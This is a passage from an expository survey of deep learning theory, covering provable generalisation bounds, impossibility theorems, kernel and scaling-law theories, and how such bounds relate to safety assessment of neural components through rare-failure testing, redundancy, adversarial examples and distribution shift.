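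Suppose a network trains on 500 examples at a learning rate of 0.05, and clipping keeps each example's slope for any weight between −0.1 and 0.1. Replacing one example changes the average slope by at most 0.0004, so it directly changes the weight by at most 0.00002 per step, or 0.002 over 100 steps. Uncertainty in the weights also makes the slopes for the other 499 examples uncertain, so the intervals of possible weights widen further as training goes on. After training, passing a test input through the network with these intervals gives a range of possible losses, and the width of that range is a proved limit on how much the replacement could change the loss.

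This limit only applies near the training set that the engineers happen to have, while the theorem on stability averages over all training sets. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker connect the two by letting G_k be a limit on the effect of one further replacement in any training set that differs from the real one in at most k examples. They then compute

B = the largest value of G_k e^(−βk) over all k from 0 to n

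With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, the average gap is at most

B · exp(β√[(n/2) ln(1/δ)] + nβ²/8)

With the default β = 1/√n and 95% confidence, the exponential factor is about 3.9. With 500 examples, the discount e^(−βk) is still about a tenth after 50 replacements. The limits therefore have to stay small even when dozens of examples change at once.

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker tested this on an artificial task with points in two crescents, on handwritten digits, on ImageNet photographs and on a hate-speech task using Twitter messages. For the hate-speech task, they trained small networks on the internal representations of three frozen language models, including Gemma-4-E2B. Most of these networks had one hidden layer of 16 neurons and were trained on 500 examples.

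The bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than earlier provable stability bounds, and competitive with estimates that approximate the necessary quantities without proof. On the crescent task, one such estimate consistently fell below the true gap, so it wasn't a valid bound. Computing the limits for 100 values of k took about two to three and a half seconds. But the bounds became looser with more layers, and Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker warn that deeper networks or longer training may make them vacuous.

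The main theorem bounds the expected gap, averaged over training sets. If one training set in 20 led to a gap of 60 points and the others to none, the expected gap would be 3 points. An engineer with the bad training set could not detect the 60-point gap from a correct bound on this average. An appendix bounds the gap of the one trained network, but it requires the range of losses possible when every training example is replaced. For 500 examples and 95% confidence, the formula multiplies the width of that range by about 56 and adds another term.

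The experiments with images and language models also used 500 or 1,000 separate validation examples to average the limits over realistic inputs. With 1,000 such examples, the held-out bound would instead limit the error rate of the one trained network to 3.9 percentage points above its measured rate. The new method's more promising feature is that it can handle training procedures that earlier stability theory could not.

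### Why no bound can be tight everywhere

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that some kinds of bounds cannot be made tight without assumptions about the task or the training method. In the paper's terms, a bound is uniformly tight if it is close to the true error for every training method and every data source.

A bound that uses only the training set, the trained network and the class of functions the network can represent cannot be tight in every case. For example, the source might draw uniformly from d images that functions in the class can label in every possible way, with at most half of the images in the training set and the trained network fitting all of those. If the network is also correct on all the unseen images, its error is zero. If the unseen images instead have random labels, the network is wrong on about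 half of them, and because they make up at least half of the total, its error is at least about a quarter. The training set, network and class are the same in both cases, so the bound is also the same, and it must be off by about an eighth or more in at least one of them.

Gastpar and colleagues proved that if the VC dimension is d and there are at most d/2 training examples, no such formula can always estimate the error to within less than about 1/8. Any such formula fails to do this for at least 49% of combinations of training method and data source. *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* (2020) has a related result for linear regression with the smallest weights that fit the data. For several natural data sources, any valid bound that uses only the fitted model, the number of examples and the confidence level must sometimes stay above a fixed value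 even as the avoidable error goes to zero. This second result requires a mild condition on how the bound changes with the number of examples.

A bound can also use knowledge of the training method, which helps in some cases. For example, if a method ignores the data and always returns the same network, that network's training error is an excellent estimate of its error on new data. But Gastpar and colleagues prove that no method can both learn certain tasks well enough and have a bound that is tight for every data source.

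Their example is parity, where the correct answer depends on whether the number of 1s in some fixed subset of the input bits is odd. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. Suppose there is too little data to single out one function, and the training method prefers functions from a certain group. If the true function is in that group, the method can find it and make no errors. If not, the method may return a function from the group that fits the data just as well but is wrong on half of all inputs. No formula can reliably distinguish the two cases from the training data, so its estimate of the error rate must sometimes be off by 0.25. With 11 possible labels instead of two, the figure is 0.45.

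These theorems are compatible with the successes described above. A PAC-Bayes bound is valid for every data source, but it can be tight only where the prior suits the task. The theorems rule out a guarantee of tightness on all tasks, but a bound may still be tight for a particular method on a particular kind of data. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that researchers look for such bounds, and they acknowledge that it is debatable which published bounds their theorems cover.

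### What a bound adds to a test set

When there is one trained network and plenty of labelled data, these bounds add almost nothing to a held-out test. The test gives a tighter bound and applies to the exact network that engineers will deploy, without randomising or compressing it. The theorems of Gastpar and colleagues also do not apply to it, because it uses data from outside the training set.

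The case for computed bounds is stronger when data are scarce. A team that holds out 100 of its 1,000 labelled examples gets a margin of 12 points and has only 900 left to train on. The self-certified networks did well in this setting.

Reusing a test set also weakens its guarantee, because the simple held-out bound assumes that the engineers chose the network without looking at the test results. If they compare 1,000 finished networks on the same 10,000 images and keep the best, the margin rises from 1.2 points to 2.2. If they keep redesigning the network in response to the results, even the wider margin is no longer valid, because its calculation requires a list of candidates fixed in advance. A PAC-Bayes bound lets engineers choose any posterior after seeing the data, but not a new prior.

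Gastpar and colleagues see purpose as the bigger difference between a held-out test and a bound. A held-out test measures performance after training and gives little insight into why a method generalises, whereas a good bound could predict how methods behave in many conditions and help people design new ones. None of the bounds in this section does this reliably yet. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, for instance, warn that a change to training may improve their bound only by making the intervals easier to compute, without making the network generalise better.

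Held-out tests and most computed bounds also assume that examples are independent. Video from a landing aircraft breaks this assumption because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If 10,000 test frames come from 100 approaches, treating each approach as one example is safer, and it widens the margin from 1.2 points to 12.

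## Why have the partial results not joined into one theory?

Each theory described so far explains part of how a network behaves, under its own assumptions about the network, the data and the training. We can combine two theories only for a network that meets the assumptions of both, and few networks do.

| Theory | Width | Data | Loss and training | What it predicts | What it can't describe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
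| Approximation theory | As many neurons as the target needs | A continuous target, or one with a finite Barron norm | No training | Whether a good network exists, and sometimes its size | Whether training finds it |
| Deep linear networks | Any | Uncorrelated inputs of equal variance | Squared loss, gradient flow, small aligned starting weights | When the network learns each component | Non-linear functions |
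| Lazy training | Infinite or very large | A fixed training set from a known source | Squared loss, very small steps | The path of training and the error on new data | Feature learning, the edge of stability |
| Feature learning at infinite width | Infinite | Mostly artificial, such as Gaussian inputs | Learning rates scaled with width | How neurons adapt to the task, which learning rates transfer | Error on new data in general |
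| Central flow | Any | Any, but only through the loss | Full-batch gradient descent, smooth loss | The average path of the weights | What the network learns, training on random batches |
| Uniform convergence | Any, if the VC dimension is finite | Independent examples from any source | Bounded loss, any method | An upper limit on the generalisation gap | Why networks that can fit random labels generalise |
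| PAC-Bayes and compression | Any | Independent examples from any source | Bounded loss, any method | An upper limit on the error of a trained, often modified, network | Why training finds compressible networks |
| Benign overfitting | Linear models only | Known variance in each direction | Squared loss, smallest weights that fit | When fitting noise is harmless | Realistic deep networks |

Even results with compatible assumptions may not connect. The central flow and a PAC-Bayes bound can both apply to the same small image network. But the central flow gives the path of the weights, while the bound depends on how precisely the data determined them, and no general formula converts one into the other. Zhao makes a similar comparison and concludes that the frameworks address different questions, so a complete theory would also have to explain how the answers interact.

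### Where two of the parts do fit together

Lazy training comes closest to a joint theory of optimisation and generalisation. The kernel K, which measures how much correcting one example changes the output on another, stays fixed during training. It therefore determines how fast the training error falls and also what the network does on new inputs. If the network's outputs start at zero and training runs until it fits all n examples, its answer on a new input x is

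f(x) = Σᵢⱼ K(x, xᵢ) (K⁻¹)ᵢⱼ yⱼ

The average error on new data also has a formula. The kernel and the data source together define a list of patterns (functions of the input), each with a strength λᵢ. The first step is to find the number κ for which

Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) = n

On average, the network then learns a share qᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) of pattern i. If the true function contains an amount vᵢ of each pattern and the labels have no noise, the expected squared error on new data is approximately

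Σᵢ (1 − qᵢ)² vᵢ² / (1 − Σᵢ qᵢ²/n)

Suppose there are 10 patterns of strength 1, 1,000 patterns of strength 0.001, and 100 training examples. Then κ is about 0.01, and the network learns 99% of each strong pattern but only 9% of each weak one. If the true function consists of strong patterns, the error is about 0.01% of its variance, but if it consists of weak ones, the error is about 100%, which is no better than always answering zero. Simon and colleagues report that theories of this kind accurately predict the test performance of linearised networks.

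The drawback is that the architecture and the data source fix the patterns and their strengths before training, whatever the labels are. Suppose the right answer is a cubic function of a single direction among 100 inputs, and the inputs are distributed equally in all directions. The kernel of an ordinary fully connected network treats all directions alike, so it gives the same strength to each of roughly 170,000 independent cubic patterns. The network then needs on the order of 170,000 examples to learn the right one. A network that learns features can turn its neurons towards the relevant direction and may need far fewer. But its kernel then changes during training in a way that depends on the labels, so it lacks the fixed strengths that the formulas above require.

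### Limits that don't commute

Most of these theories simplify the problem by letting some quantity grow without bound or shrink to zero. When two quantities do this, the result can depend on which limit is taken first.

In linear regression, the error depends on how the number of features d and the number of examples n go to infinity. The smallest-weight fit misses a share 1 − n/d of the real pattern if d is greater than n, and nothing if n is greater than d. If n goes to infinity first and d afterwards, the fit misses nothing. If d goes to infinity first, it misses everything, and increasing n afterwards doesn't help. If both grow with d = 2n, it misses half. The peak of double descent also disappears unless both grow together.

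An infinitely wide network can fit any fixed training set perfectly, so a theory that takes the width to infinity first can't describe how the loss depends on the size of the model. Simon and colleagues think that a theory of efficient large-scale training will probably need a joint limit, because developers increase the amount of data along with the number of weights. Depth causes similar trouble because there are two rival ways of scaling a transformer's layers, and theorists also have to consider the ratio of width to depth, which affects the result in simpler deep networks.

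Many theorists still believe that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to some infinite network, much as a weather model approximates continuous air with a grid. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis. On this view, finite size usually makes a network worse and is worthwhile only because it saves data, memory and computation. They say the hypothesis would be false if finite size had a general benefit that nothing else could provide. Nobody has stated it precisely enough to prove, and the dependence on order means someone would first have to determine which infinite network is the right one.

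### No mathematical description of natural data

The formula for lazy training depends on the strengths of the patterns in the data source. A theorist can calculate these for Gaussian inputs but has to measure them for photographs of runways, because nobody has an equation for what produces the photographs.

Any theory of deep learning must include some account of the data. According to David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem (1996), all learning methods do equally well on unseen inputs if we average over every possible way of labelling them. Deep learning must therefore depend on regularities in its data. Simon and colleagues list several that researchers have found: word frequencies follow a power law, images have power-law spectra and structure at many scales, and both text and images are built hierarchically from parts. But they leave open which statistics determine what a network learns,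 and whether these are the same for different architectures and stages of training.

Some critics think the data is the whole problem. They argue that the important complexity is probably there, because theories of training have become mathematically sophisticated without connecting to the largest language models. Others reply that the no-free-lunch theorem applies to the learner as much as to the data. In support of this, networks trained on the same photographs differed widely in accuracy, though that doesn't make the data any easier to describe. Simon and colleagues want a theory of both the structure in data and how networks learn it.

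### Several meanings of "feature"

In the theory of lazy and feature-learning networks, a network learns features if its hidden neurons' outputs on a given input change during training. Simon and colleagues say that everyone accepts this as a minimum, but that the full definition is much debated. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to identify the internal mechanisms of trained networks, usually mean something more specific by a feature: something meaningful that the network represents, often as a direction in the space of neuron outputs. They typically assume that each feature is active on only a small share of inputs and that the network combines simple features into complex ones.

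Training could change every hidden neuron of the runway network, and so learn features in the minimal sense, without producing any direction that corresponds to "threshold marking". A proof that wide networks learn features in this sense therefore doesn't justify an interpretability researcher's search for such directions.

A related problem affects comparisons between networks. Researchers have found that the internal representations of vision models and language models become more alike as the models improve, which suggests that a theory may have something general to describe. But Simon and colleagues cite 2026 work showing that this convergence depends crucially on how one measures similarity.

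### Different questions and new designs

Worst-case bounds and average-case predictions can't simply be added together. Suppose one theorist proves that the finite-data error S is at most 5%, and another predicts that the optimisation error O is typically 0.5%. Putting both numbers into the inequality R(f̂) ≤ R* + A + O + 2S doesn't give a bound, because O may be much larger in an unusual training run, and it doesn't give a good prediction, because S may be far above the typical gap. The two kinds of result also rest on different assumptions, since a bound should hold for as many data sources as possible, whereas an accurate prediction needs a specific source.

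Developers also keep changing what theorists have to explain. Transformers can grow in the number of attention heads (attention steps that run side by side), the size of each head and the length of the text. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks, add the number, size and sparsity of these experts. Theorists can take each of these quantities to infinity, which raises more questions about the order in which to take these limits. Training methods change too. Simon and colleagues note that newer optimisers such as Adam and Muon consistently beat plain stochastic gradient descent on large language models, for reasons that are still unclear. Zhao adds that learning from examples in a prompt, image generation and training on human preferences all involve objects that were not central to older theories.

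### Neural scaling laws

Neural scaling laws are a good test of how far theory has come, because researchers can measure them precisely. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that the test loss of language models falls as a power law in the amount of data, the number of weights and the amount of computation. For a model trained on P tokens, when nothing else limits it, the law is

L(P) = L₀ + c/P^α

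Here L₀ is the loss that no amount of data can remove, and c and α are constants. Halving the rest of the loss takes 2^(1/α) times as much data, which is 8 times as much if α is 1/3 and about 140 times as much if α is 0.14.

The usual explanation is that the data themselves contain power laws. Suppose a language model has to learn many separate skills, and the k-th most common skill is needed in a share of the text proportional to 1/k^(1+a). If the model has learned the K most common skills, the loss from the rest is roughly proportional to 1/K^a, which is also a power law. But predicting α this way requires knowing what the skills are and how often each one occurs.

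Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, replace the skills with two quantities that they can measure:

1. The correlation between two tokens n places apart falls like 1/n^β. Estimating it from P tokens produces random errors of about 1/√P, so the model can only detect correlations up to the distance n* = P^(1/(2β)).
2. The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n tokens, falls towards its minimum like 1/n^γ.
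3. If the model quickly learns to use everything within n*, its removable loss is proportional to 1/n*^γ, which equals 1/P^(γ/(2β)).

So α should be γ/(2β). For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, which gives an α of 0.185. For WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted α is 0.141. Both predictions agree well with the losses of small transformers that Cagnetta and colleagues trained from scratch, and the team fitted no parameters to those learning curves.

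The prediction still depends partly on training. They estimated γ from the losses of trained models, because there are far too many possible contexts to measure it by counting, and checked that different architectures gave consistent values. They also used only the WikiText correlations up to about 32 tokens, because the full range doesn't follow a single power law. In all their experiments, n* was at most a few tens of tokens, while leading models have contexts of over 100,000 tokens. They expect the third step to fail for kernel methods, which learn too slowly within n*. If so, lazy training would be a poor guide to how language models scale.

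Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue almost the opposite, that the exponents hardly depend on the data. For a transformer of width m and depth ℓ, trained for a time τ (the number of steps weighted by the learning rate), they propose

L = L₀ + a/τ^(1/3) + b/m + c/ℓ

They attribute the exponent of 1/3 to softmax, the operation that turns a model's scores into probabilities, because its gradients shrink as the model learns to predict confidently. The 1/m term comes from packing more concepts into a layer than it has dimensions, which makes them interfere with each other. The 1/ℓ term arises if the layers make similar corrections whose errors partly average out. The data and the details of the architecture affect only a, b and c.

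Since large models usually see each token about once, training time is roughly proportional to the amount of data, which gives α = 1/3. For Chinchilla, a family of language models, the original estimate of α was 0.28, and a later analysis gave 0.37. Liu and Gore count both as close to 1/3. But halving this part of the loss would take about 12 times as much data with the first value and 6.5 times with the second, so the agreement is fairly loose. Their formula also fits two other model families, though they say their hypothesis needs more verification.

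The two theories may both be right about different situations. Cagnetta and colleagues studied models limited by the amount of data, while Liu and Gore describe models limited by the number of training steps. Changing the text should change the exponent when data is the limit, but only the coefficients when training steps are. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) isolates a third limit, the model's width. Its model is simple enough to solve because it predicts each token from the previous one alone and uses fixed random representations. The predicted curves closely match experiments on real text and suggest the power law in word frequencies may underlie scaling with both width and training.

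Simon and colleagues conclude that no framework can yet reliably predict the exponents across realistic settings. They also write that the observed exponents don't look like simple fractions, which is hard to reconcile with Liu and Gore's exponent of 1/3. Theorists therefore still disagree about whether the exponents come mainly from the data or from the network.

### The case for a "learning mechanics"

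Simon and colleagues nevertheless think the pieces are turning into one theory, which they call learning mechanics and which would describe training much as physics describes motion. Like statistical mechanics, it would predict overall quantities such as the loss rather than the value of every weight. They give five lines of evidence: solvable models, informative limits, simple empirical laws, theories of training settings, and behaviour that different networks share. Their examples include deep linear networks, lazy training, the edge of stability and µP.

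Some of the empirical laws have already led to explanations. In deep linear networks, researchers noticed that certain combinations of weights stay constant during training. In the two-weight network w₁w₂x with target slope s, gradient flow changes w₁ at the rate w₂(s − w₁w₂) and w₂ at the rate w₁(s − w₁w₂), so w₁² and w₂² change at the same rate and w₁² − w₂² stays constant. Theorists later traced this to a symmetry, since doubling one weight and halving the other leaves the output the same. This argument also yields conserved quantities in non-linear networks, and physicists derive conservation of energy and momentum from symmetries in a similar way.

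The most striking example of shared behaviour comes from diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Models with quite different architectures produce nearly identical images when they start from the same noise. If architectural details matter so little, a simple explanation may exist.

Simon and colleagues prefer average-case accuracy to worst-case bounds. They expect learning mechanics to break down for many small or specially constructed networks, and they accept this in exchange for a simple theory of the networks they care about. It could well break down for the collision-avoidance controller.

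They also respond to the objection that decades of work have produced no theory, saying that deep learning's success is recent, that experiments are now cheap and plentiful, and that other sciences took decades too. They concede that a theory of whole language models is a long way off, but say that theories of individual components already help with tasks such as choosing learning rates and designing optimisers. They add that even if AI systems eventually work out the theory, people will still need a version they can understand to oversee those systems.

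Critics say that the research has mostly explained phenomena that were already known, and that engineers who build language models have made little use of it. µP is the main exception, but critics argue that developers could have found its rules by experiment or with a toy model. The objection about toy models is not very damaging, since Simon and colleagues favour simple models themselves. The lack of other applications is more serious, and they admit that theory plays little role in everyday practice.

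Another criticism is that learning mechanics would be too narrow to count as a theory of deep learning. It doesn't try to find out which algorithm a particular network has learned, so it couldn't be used to audit that network. Simon and colleagues leave that task to mechanistic interpretability, which they compare to biology, while they compare learning mechanics to physics. This division of labour is reasonable, but their theory could succeed completely and still leave much of a network's behaviour unexplained.

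### Other routes to a theory

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory starts from the geometry of the loss. In a neural network, many different weight settings can compute the same function, so the best settings often form intersecting curves or surfaces rather than isolated points. For example, with two weights between −1 and 1, the loss w₁² + w₂² is below 0.0001 only in a circle with an area of about 0.0003. The loss (w₁w₂)² is below 0.0001 in a cross-shaped region along the axes with an area of about 0.22, some 700 times as large.

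The theory measures this with the learning coefficient λ. As the permitted loss ε shrinks, the volume of good settings shrinks roughly like ε^λ, with λ equal to 1 for the first loss and ½ for the second. Bayesian learning spreads probability over weight settings according to how well they explain the data. With n examples it favours the region with the lowest value of

n × (average loss) + λ ln n

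Suppose region A has an average loss 0.01 higher than region B, but a λ lower by 10. Bayesian learning favors A until there are about 9,100 examples, then switches to B. This may explain sudden changes in what a network has learned. But gradient descent isn't Bayesian learning, and its changes happen over training steps rather than as the dataset grows. Simon and colleagues see researchers in this field as pursuing the same goal with different tools.

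The information-theoretic approach treats learning as compression. On this view, a network generalises if its weights or hidden layers keep the information that helps prediction and discard the rest. This approach has produced some of the non-vacuous bounds for language models, and Simon and colleagues expect some version of this view to hold. But it doesn't yet explain why gradient descent finds compressible networks, and explaining that requires studying training.

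Zhao is less committed to a single theory. He describes the field as plural, and doesn't consider this a weakness as long as it is clear what each theory explains, what it assumes and where it stops applying. This is a fair description of the field today, and Simon and colleagues also accept that no unified framework exists. Zhao and Simon's group differ mainly in what they expect to happen next.

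### What would count as unification

Simon and colleagues regard predicting scaling exponents from first principles as a decisive test for any theory of scaling laws. A unified theory would also have to predict how training proceeds, which features the network learns and how large its error on new data will be, given the architecture, the training settings and statistics of the data. It should include the existing theories as special cases and predict when each applies, for instance whether a given network will train lazily or learn features.

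The runway network would be a good test. Before anyone trained it, the theory would have to use the same equations to predict both the network's average corner error after 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 images and how its sharpness would change during training. The formula of Cagnetta and colleagues, even if it could be adapted to images, would predict only how fast the error falls as the dataset grows. It doesn't give the coefficient, so an engineer couldn't use it to work out whether the error after 10,000 images would be half a pixel or five pixels.

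## Would a tight bound on average error make a network safe?

*Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (Kaindl and Kramer, 2020) proposes that engineers use generalisation bounds in the hazard analysis of a whole system, as they already use hardware failure rates. Most computed bounds are too loose for this, but suppose a perfectly tight one guaranteed that the runway network misplaces a corner by more than two pixels in at most one in 10,000 new images from the same source as its training data. That rate may still be far too high for safety. The images that cause errors may also differ very little from ordinary ones, the source may change, and the two-pixel limit may not capture what makes a landing safe.

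The proposal can work when a failure is not serious. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, considers a network that looks for "No Entry" signs in camera images from a taxiing aircraft. The system warns the crew if the network finds the sign in at least six of 12 successive images. Pilots watch for the signs too, so a missed warning counts as a minor failure, and the system is allowed to miss a sign in one taxi operation in 5,000. If the network has a 12.4% chance of missing the sign in each image, independently of the others, the chance of seven or more misses is about 0.02%, which just meets the target. Pai calculates that about 26,000 independent samples are enough to check such an error rate to within 1.2 percentage points.

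The calculation depends heavily on the errors being independent. If glare affects all 12 images alike, so that the network misses the sign in either all of them or none, the system fails in 12.4% of taxi operations, which is 620 times the acceptable rate. The average error per image is the same in both cases.

### Failures too rare to test for

Let p be the probability of failure in one trial. The probability of n independent trials without a failure is

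(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ e^(−pn)

The right-hand side is 5% when pn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. So if p were above 3/n, there would be at most a 5% chance of seeing no failures in n trials. After n trials without a failure, statisticians state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 3/n. The probability that the rate is at most 3/n need not be 95%, because it also depends on how plausible higher rates were before the test.

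No generalisation bound that holds with 95% confidence for every data source can always be below 3/n, where n is the sample size. Suppose a network is wrong only on a rare kind of image that makes up slightly less than 3/n of the source. More than 5% of samples of n images contain none of these. Such samples can't be used to distinguish the network from a flawless one, so a bound that was below 3/n on all of them would be wrong more than 5% of the time.

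Showing by testing that a system meets aviation's target of at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours therefore requires about three billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the target is still reasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Their calculation implies that the fleet flies about 100 million hours in that time, so the test would need about 30 times as many hours as the fleet flies in its working life.

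Their own analysis is Bayesian, so it starts from an assessor's beliefs and updates them with evidence. An assessor with no prior belief who sees a system run for t hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without failure. To give even odds of a billion more failure-free hours, the assessor must first watch the system run that long without failure.

Butler and Finelli independently reached the same conclusion at about the same time in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. At that rate, one copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running side by side would take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure.

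They also asked whether engineers could save time by fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating from the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take over 300,000 years. The extrapolation would be even less reliable for a neural network, because retraining can change every weight and may introduce new failures while removing old ones.

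Simulation makes long tests more practical. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that fast computers have shifted the limits of testing, but they point out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulator is faithful and correctly recognises failures. For the runway network, the simulator would have to produce realistic images of conditions that nobody has photographed.

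### Prior knowledge and redundancy

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows how much that knowledge can help when testing self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the 3/n rule, a self-driving car must drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers.

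Now suppose the assessor is already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver, perhaps because a simple, verified backup system can always stop it. This leaves many possible beliefs about the other 10%. The method, called conservative Bayesian inference, uses the one that makes the final confidence lowest. For a car with no deaths on record, this puts all the remaining 10% on a death rate just above the human one. Write p for the human rate and ε for the rate that is 100 times lower. After n miles without a death, the odds that the car is safe enough are

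(0.9 / 0.1) · e^((p − ε)n)

The odds start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence, which takes 69 million miles. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence has odds of 1 to 9 and needs 476 million miles, considerably more than the 3/n rule requires.

Under the same formula, an aircraft system would still need about 750 million hours of testing, or 86,000 years, even if the assessor started with 90% confidence that it was 100 times safer than the target of one failure per billion hours. Starting with more than 95% confidence would remove the need for testing, but then all the evidence for safety would have to come from elsewhere. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anyone could justify such strong prior belief for complex software, though they did not dispute that it would reduce testing.

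*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) suggests deriving the prior confidence from how engineers built and checked the network, including generalisation bounds and formal verification. A bound on average error is then useful as one piece of evidence among several. But a bound of one error in 10,000 images only weakly supports a belief that the network will fail at most once in a billion hours.

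The other way to reduce testing is redundancy. Suppose three programs vote on one decision every second, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any given decision. Butler and Finelli calculate that if the programs fail independently, two or more fail together about once in 100 million hours. If they always fail on the same inputs, the system is no better than a single program, which fails about once in 280 hours.

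The reliability of a redundant system depends on how often its components fail together, and measuring that takes as long as testing the whole system. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too. Redundancy still made systems more reliable in such experiments, but by much less than a calculation assuming independence suggests. Two runway networks trained on the same images would probably both perform poorly when the sun is low.

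### Inputs chosen to cause errors

An average also gives little weight to inputs that almost never occur by chance but that an attacker can construct. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) describes adversarial examples as inputs with seemingly imperceptible changes that make an otherwise accurate network give the wrong answer. An attacker might change every pixel of a runway image very slightly, in a pattern calculated to move the corners the network predicts.

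A network can be right on 99% of inputs and still have an error close to nearly every one of them. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, showed that this can be unavoidable in high dimensions. For data spread evenly over spheres, they proved an upper limit on the average distance from a point to the nearest error. The limit depends on the error rate but not on the network.

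On a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, the position of a random point along any given direction is roughly normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√d, so nearly all points lie close to the middle. If a network is wrong on 1% of the sphere, the errors are farthest from the other points, on average, when they all sit in a cap at one end. This cap starts 2.33 standard deviations from the middle, so a typical point is only about 2.33/√d from the cap.

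With 50,000 dimensions, about as many as a runway image has pixels, that distance is about 1% of the radius, while two random points are about 141% of the radius apart. Making the network more accurate barely helps. An error rate of one in a million raises the average distance to at most 2.1%, and one in a billion to at most 2.7%. Gilmer and colleagues trained several kinds of network on such data and found that the average distance to an error was close to this limit.

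Real images are not spread evenly over a sphere. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao doubts that the geometry of a sphere alone explains practical adversarial examples, since real data may lie near a more structured surface. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell start from that possibility. If images lie on a low-dimensional surface in a high-dimensional space, many directions lead off the surface. A network can classify images on the surface well and still be wrong just off it, where it had no training examples.

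The geometry of the sphere has a counterpart in experiments on real images. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) compares the error rate under random noise with the distance to the nearest error. For a linear classifier on images of 3,072 numbers, a 1% error rate under random changes of total size 5.54 implies an error at a distance of 0.23. The random change is more than 20 times as large because hardly any of it points towards the boundary. The neural networks in the experiments followed nearly the same relationship on most test images.

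How much this matters depends on who supplies the input. Weather and sensor noise are not chosen to cause errors, so a network with adversarial examples everywhere may still land aircraft reliably. An agent that reads emails from strangers is more exposed, because some of them may be looking for text that makes it leak a file. The collision-avoidance controller has only five input variables, so this argument from high dimensions doesn't apply to it, and it is small enough to make proofs about every possible input practical.

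### The extra data that robustness needs

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), by Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues, describes a task in which one training example is enough for good average accuracy but far from enough for robustness. Each example is a list of d numbers. In one class, each number is a fixed mean plus independent Gaussian noise. The other class has the same noise, but its means have the opposite signs.

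Suppose d = 10,000, the averages are +1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. A simple classifier multiplies each training example by its class and uses the average of the results as its weights. With one training example, the signal adds 10,000 to a new input's score in favour of the right class, while noise typically shifts the score by about 2,600, so the classifier is wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

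Suppose an attacker can change each number by up to 0.5, a tenth of the noise. The best attack moves every number against the sign of its weight, which shifts the score by 0.5 times the sum of the weights' sizes. After one training example, the weights are mostly noise and have an average size of about 4, so the attack shifts the score by about 20,000 and nearly always succeeds. After 25 training examples, much of the noise has averaged out and the average size is about 1.2. The attack then shifts the score by only about 5,800 and nearly always fails.

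The theorem covers every learning method, not just this classifier. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) summarises it as saying that robustness requires at least on the order of √d examples, where d is the count of numbers in each example, if the attacker can change every number by a fixed amount. With 50,000 numbers, √d is about 220. Schmidt and colleagues also found that the amount of extra data needed for robustness depends on the kind of data. In a second task, where every number is +1 or −1, robustness takes hardly any extra data, because rounding each changed number to the nearer of the two values undoes small attacks.

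A team with enough images to certify a low average error may have far too few to train a robust network. The team can't detect this from the average error, because it is about as low after one training example as after 25.

### When the source changes

So far the data source has stayed the same. Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved the best-known bound for a change of source in 2010. For a yes-or-no task, write R_old(h) and R_new(h) for the error of a predictor h on the old and new sources. Every h in the set F of functions that the network can represent satisfies

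R_new(h) ≤ R_old(h) + D + λ

- D is the largest change, for any two functions in F, in how often they disagree when the old inputs give way to the new ones.
- λ is the lowest value of R_old(g) + R_new(g) that any single function g in F can reach.

To see why, let g be the function that reaches λ. On the new source, h can be wrong only where g is wrong or the two disagree, so R_new(h) is at most R_new(g) plus their rate of disagreement there. On the old source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is at most R_old(h) + R_old(g). The rate on the new source is at most D higher. Adding these terms gives the bound, since R_old(g) + R_new(g) is λ.

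A perfect generalisation bound limits only R_old(h). Engineers can estimate D from unlabelled images, but D tends to be large for a flexible network. If F contains two functions that agree on every old image and disagree on every new one, D is 100% and the bound on new error is vacuous.

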